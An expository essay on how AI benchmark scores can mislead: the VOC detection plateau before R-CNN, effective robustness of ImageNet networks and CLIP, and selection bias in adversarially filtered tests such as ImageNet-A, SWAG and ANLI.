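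Test makers have meanwhile produced new exams that leave models plenty of room to improve. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built one of them, GDPx, from work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12% on it in November 2026.

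## Which slowdowns were real, and can a harder test tell?

A ceiling can't explain a slowdown on a test where scores are still far below the maximum. Progress in object detection slowed between 2010 and 2012, when the best systems scored about 40%. For most of the 2010s, image networks also became more accurate without becoming any less sensitive to a change in the photographs used to test them.

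### Object detection before R-CNN

PASCAL VOC was the standard test of object detection before ImageNet added a detection task. It worked in much the same way and was also scored by mean average precision, but it had 20 kinds of object instead of 200. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) described progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with researchers making small gains by combining existing systems or slightly changing successful ones. On the 2010 version of the test, the best score before the paper's own was 40.4%.

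The older systems relied on features that people had designed by hand, mainly counts of the directions in which edges run within small blocks of a picture. Girshick and colleagues' system, R-CNN, used learned features instead:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region into a square of fixed size and runs it through AlexNet's network, which turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers.
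3. A simple classifier for each kind of object scores the region from those numbers.
4. R-CNN discards any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box for the same kind of object.

VOC had too few labelled pictures to train such a large network, so the team first trained it on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and then adapted it to VOC. R-CNN scored 53.7%, 13 points above the previous best. An older system that used the same proposed regions with hand-designed features scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% even without its final step of adjusting the boxes, so most of its advantage over that system came from the learned features.

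The slowdown in detection on VOC was real, but it was limited to one family of methods. AlexNet had already won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and researchers at that year's workshop argued about whether its success would carry over to detection on VOC. Someone who followed only VOC would have been right that detection had slowed, but couldn't have known that the remedy already existed.

### Accuracy without robustness

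ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet both involve a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is tested on. Scores on both rose during the 2010s, but a network that improves on ImageNet will usually do better on other photographs too. Taori and colleagues asked whether networks had also become more robust, meaning that they lost less accuracy than expected when the photographs changed.

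The size of the loss alone is a poor measure. In one of their examples, a network falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The more accurate network has lost almost three times as much. To allow for this, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of network f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the new one. β gives the accuracy on the new test expected of an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by converting the scores of ordinary networks to log-odds and fitting a straight line. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

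They tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2, the ordinary networks, from AlexNet in 2012 to EfficientNet in 2019, lay almost exactly on the line. Better designs had raised accuracy on the new photographs by the expected amount.

Another 86 networks used techniques meant to increase robustness. Many of these techniques helped with artificially altered pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones, but effective robustness to such alterations correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness to the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

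Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several kinds of new photograph, and it didn't help reliably. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another network trained on the same 300 million pictures gained no effective robustness. Training on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

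Models had room to improve, since trained people are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet. The models' accuracy on new photographs had risen throughout the decade, but their robustness in this narrower sense had stagnated.

### CLIP and the search for a cause

CLIP seemed to end the stagnation in 2021. OpenAI's report on the model, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), found that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other photographs by up to 75%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts that a network with CLIP's ImageNet score of 76% will score about 64% on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 70%, so its effective robustness was about 6 points, compared with 1.1 for Noisy Student.

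Much of this advantage disappeared when OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet by training a simple classifier on CLIP's unchanged features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. But average accuracy on the seven other test sets fell slightly, and accuracy on ObjectNet fell by 3.8 points. OpenAI couldn't say why, because CLIP differed from earlier networks in its data, its use of captions and its training method all at once.

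Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They then trained one network on the photographs with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The network trained with text was no more robust than the one trained with labels.

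Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, converted the captions into category labels wherever they contained a category's name, and discarded the text. A network trained without any language model could match the robustness of one trained in CLIP's way. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came from more varied pictures, and that captions helped only indirectly, by removing the need to label those pictures by hand.

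Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, objected to the usual way of measuring robustness. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on the captioned Flickr pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the new test. The Flickr networks looked more robust when they predicted ImageNetV2 scores from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when they predicted those scores from accuracy on other Flickr pictures. A network looks robust when the standard test doesn't resemble its training data, because it scores low on that test, which lowers the predicted score it is compared with.

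Shi and colleagues' remedy was to predict from both scores:

β(x, y) = σ(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the accuracies on the two standard tests, logit converts them to log-odds, σ converts the result back to an accuracy, and w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the formula to many networks. With this baseline, the average effective robustness of CLIP-style networks trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, fell from 6.0 points to zero. The method requires knowing a network's training data, so it can't directly settle the question for OpenAI's own CLIP, whose data are private.

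Perhaps the web pictures included images very like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes removing the training pictures most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy didn't fall significantly. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6% of the remaining pictures were drawings, paintings and other renditions. A network could have learned to recognise a sketched dog from these without seeing a near-copy of a test picture.

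Researchers trained classifiers to sort LAION into photographs and renditions, then trained CLIP-style networks on 57 million images in different mixtures of the two. The scores are averages over test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
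| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data more than halved accuracy on renditions but did not lower it on photographs, including those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. So CLIP recognizes drawings largely because it trained on them, but it doesn't need them to recognize objects in odd positions. OpenAI had noticed a similar limit with the handwritten digits in MNIST. CLIP read only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working on the raw pixels, and its training data contained almost no similar images.

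The gains in accuracy on unusual photographs were therefore real, but it is less clear that networks got better at handling kinds of pictures missing from their training data. Robustness in that stricter sense may have continued to stagnate while the training data grew to cover more of the tests.

### Three reasons for a flat curve

Long flat stretches like the one on VOC are common. Ott and colleagues used a program to group 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. The curves came from 654 benchmarks in vision and language, and they included only those with at least five results spread over at least a year. About 43% (460) resembled continuous growth. Another 35% (378) rose early and then flattened, and 22% (241) stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump.

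Ott and colleagues give three causes for a flat curve: techniques stalled, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the ceiling. The curve's shape alone doesn't show which one applies. To compare benchmarks, they divide each gain by the distance between the first and last record. Suppose the records on one test are 20%, 38% and 40%, and those on another are 50%, 95% and 100%. On both tests, the first step covers 90% of the distance and the second covers 10%, although one test has 60 points left and the other has none.

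The data end in mid-2022, so some of the curves that flattened may have jumped since.

Lost interest is probably a common cause of slowdowns, since only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks in one study had results from three or more different dates. Researchers can also lose interest before a problem is solved. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, research on carrying skills from one kind of picture to another "mostly came to a halt" once networks trained on web pictures began to do well on drawings, though their experiment suggests that the problem remained.

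### How a harder test can mislead

A fast rise in scores on a harder test suggests that the old test was failing to measure progress. But the rise can have other causes, including the way researchers build such tests.

Many harder tests consist of questions that an existing model got wrong. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of those questions are the same for both. The models are equally accurate, but on a test made from the 100 questions the old model missed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 60%.

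In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that a test built from an old model's mistakes rewards new models for being different, even if they are no better. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the old model's training data, so that the new model makes fewer of the same mistakes. The test also leaves out what the old model could already do, so it wouldn't show whether a new model had lost those skills.

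ImageNet-A fits this warning. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50, the network used to select the pictures, scored about as well as guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They mention a similar case in language, SWAG, a test of common sense built by filtering out questions that models could easily answer. When it appeared in 2018, the best machine score was 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert, and BERT scored 86% two months later.

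BERT also scored much higher than earlier models on other tests, so the jump on SWAG wasn't only a product of the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of filtering by itself in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the same four language tests separately with each of 18 models. For each filtering model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few easy questions remained. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

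Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models had scored between 80 and 90% on MNLI, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking also changed from one filter to the next. A model tested on data filtered with its own pretrained version usually fell several places and never rose.

The questions left after filtering were also the ones on which human annotators had disagreed most. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but mislabelled questions would lower the highest achievable score. If 30 of the old model's 100 mistakes in the example above were errors in the answer key, and the key had no others, filtering would raise the share of faulty questions from 3% to 30%. The highest achievable score on the harder test would then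 be about 70%.

Tests with questions written to fool a model showed signs of the same bias. RoBERTa was the target in the last two rounds of ANLI, a set of inference problems written this way. It scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance.

Phang and colleagues, who included Bowman, nevertheless defend careful use of the method. Filtering made the tests harder for models in general, not just for the one used as the filter. Some changes in ranking are also to be expected when all the scores are close to chance. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Using several different models as filters might reduce the bias, but it would take more resources and wouldn't remove the disputed questions. Those questions could even be useful if models had to predict how people's answers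 would divide.

Bowman and Dahl are more sceptical, but they see a place for occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems, alongside an ordinary test.

This defence justifies using filtered questions to expose a weakness or make a test harder. But the first jump in scores after filtering still isn't a fair measure of progress, because the old model's score is low by design. SuperGLUE has a milder form of this problem, since its creators chose whole tasks, rather than single questions, on which BERT did badly.

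Researchers also build systems specifically for new tests, as they did for SQuAD 2.0. Tuning CLIP to ImageNet raised its score there by 9.2 points but brought no general improvement on other photographs. To guard against this kind of tuning, Girshick and colleagues made their design choices on the 2007 version of VOC and submitted each of R-CNN's two main variants to the later tests only once. With the same settings, R-CNN also scored 31.4% on ImageNet's 2013 detection test, seven points above the next best system.

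In other cases, as Ott and colleagues note, shortcuts had inflated the old scores. Lower scores on a successor without those shortcuts then partly correct for that inflation. If many of the early gains on the old test came from shortcuts, real progress was slower at first, and slowed less later, than the scores suggested.

A harder test may also measure something other than what its creators intended. CounterAnimals, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models did much worse on the unusual photographs, and the test's creators blamed the backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the animals from their backgrounds. For some models, the gap between the two sets of photographs hardly changed. It was still about 10 points for one model and 6 for another.

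*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead covered parts of a picture and recorded how the model's answer changed. It traced the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals. A model could therefore score better on CounterAnimals by getting better at telling similar species apart, even if it relied on backgrounds as much as before.

### Checks that separate the explanations

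Many of these problems become visible when researchers run old and new systems on both tests. On ImageNetV2, the ordinary networks stay in nearly the same order and lie along a smooth line, as expected if the new test is harder but measures much the same ability. On ImageNet-A, the line bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50 because of how the test's creators chose the pictures. A system that lies far from the line, as CLIP does, has probably learned from different data. Researchers need results from the old systems to tell whether gains on the new test are any faster than before.

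A new test set collected in the same way as the old one, such as ImageNetV2, shows whether systems have merely adapted to a particular set of questions. But it also repeats the biases of the original collection method. When OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet, CLIP's score also rose on ImageNetV2 but fell on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of renditions.

Models trained on web data also need to be checked for copies of test items in their training data. OpenAI searched CLIP's data for copies of pictures from 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. OpenAI found no overlap with ObjectNet, whose photographs were newer than CLIP's training data. This kind of search can't detect the subtler overlap that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, in which the training data contain many pictures of the same kind as those in the test.

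Error analysis is slower, but it can show how much room for improvement is left. Girshick and colleagues sorted R-CNN's mistakes by type and found that the most common was a slightly misplaced box. Adding a step to correct the boxes raised the score on VOC 2010 from 50.2% to 53.7%, so these were clearly real mistakes by the system. On ImageNet, by contrast, reviewers examined the best models' remaining errors and found that nearly half were actually correct answers.

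Tests that weren't built against a particular model avoid the selection bias but have other weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl point out that experts tend to write questions about whatever they already study, while crowd workers write many easy, repetitive ones. A test full of easy questions has to be very large to separate good systems. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Treating the two scores as independent samples lowers the factor to about 12, but a test of 3,000 questions would still have to grow to 36,000.

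ObjectNet does well on most of these checks, so its scores are better evidence of progress after 2017 than ImageNet-A scores, even though ImageNet-A scores rose more. SuperGLUE scores are weaker evidence of progress in language, although comparing RoBERTa with later systems is less prone to selection bias than comparing any system with BERT.
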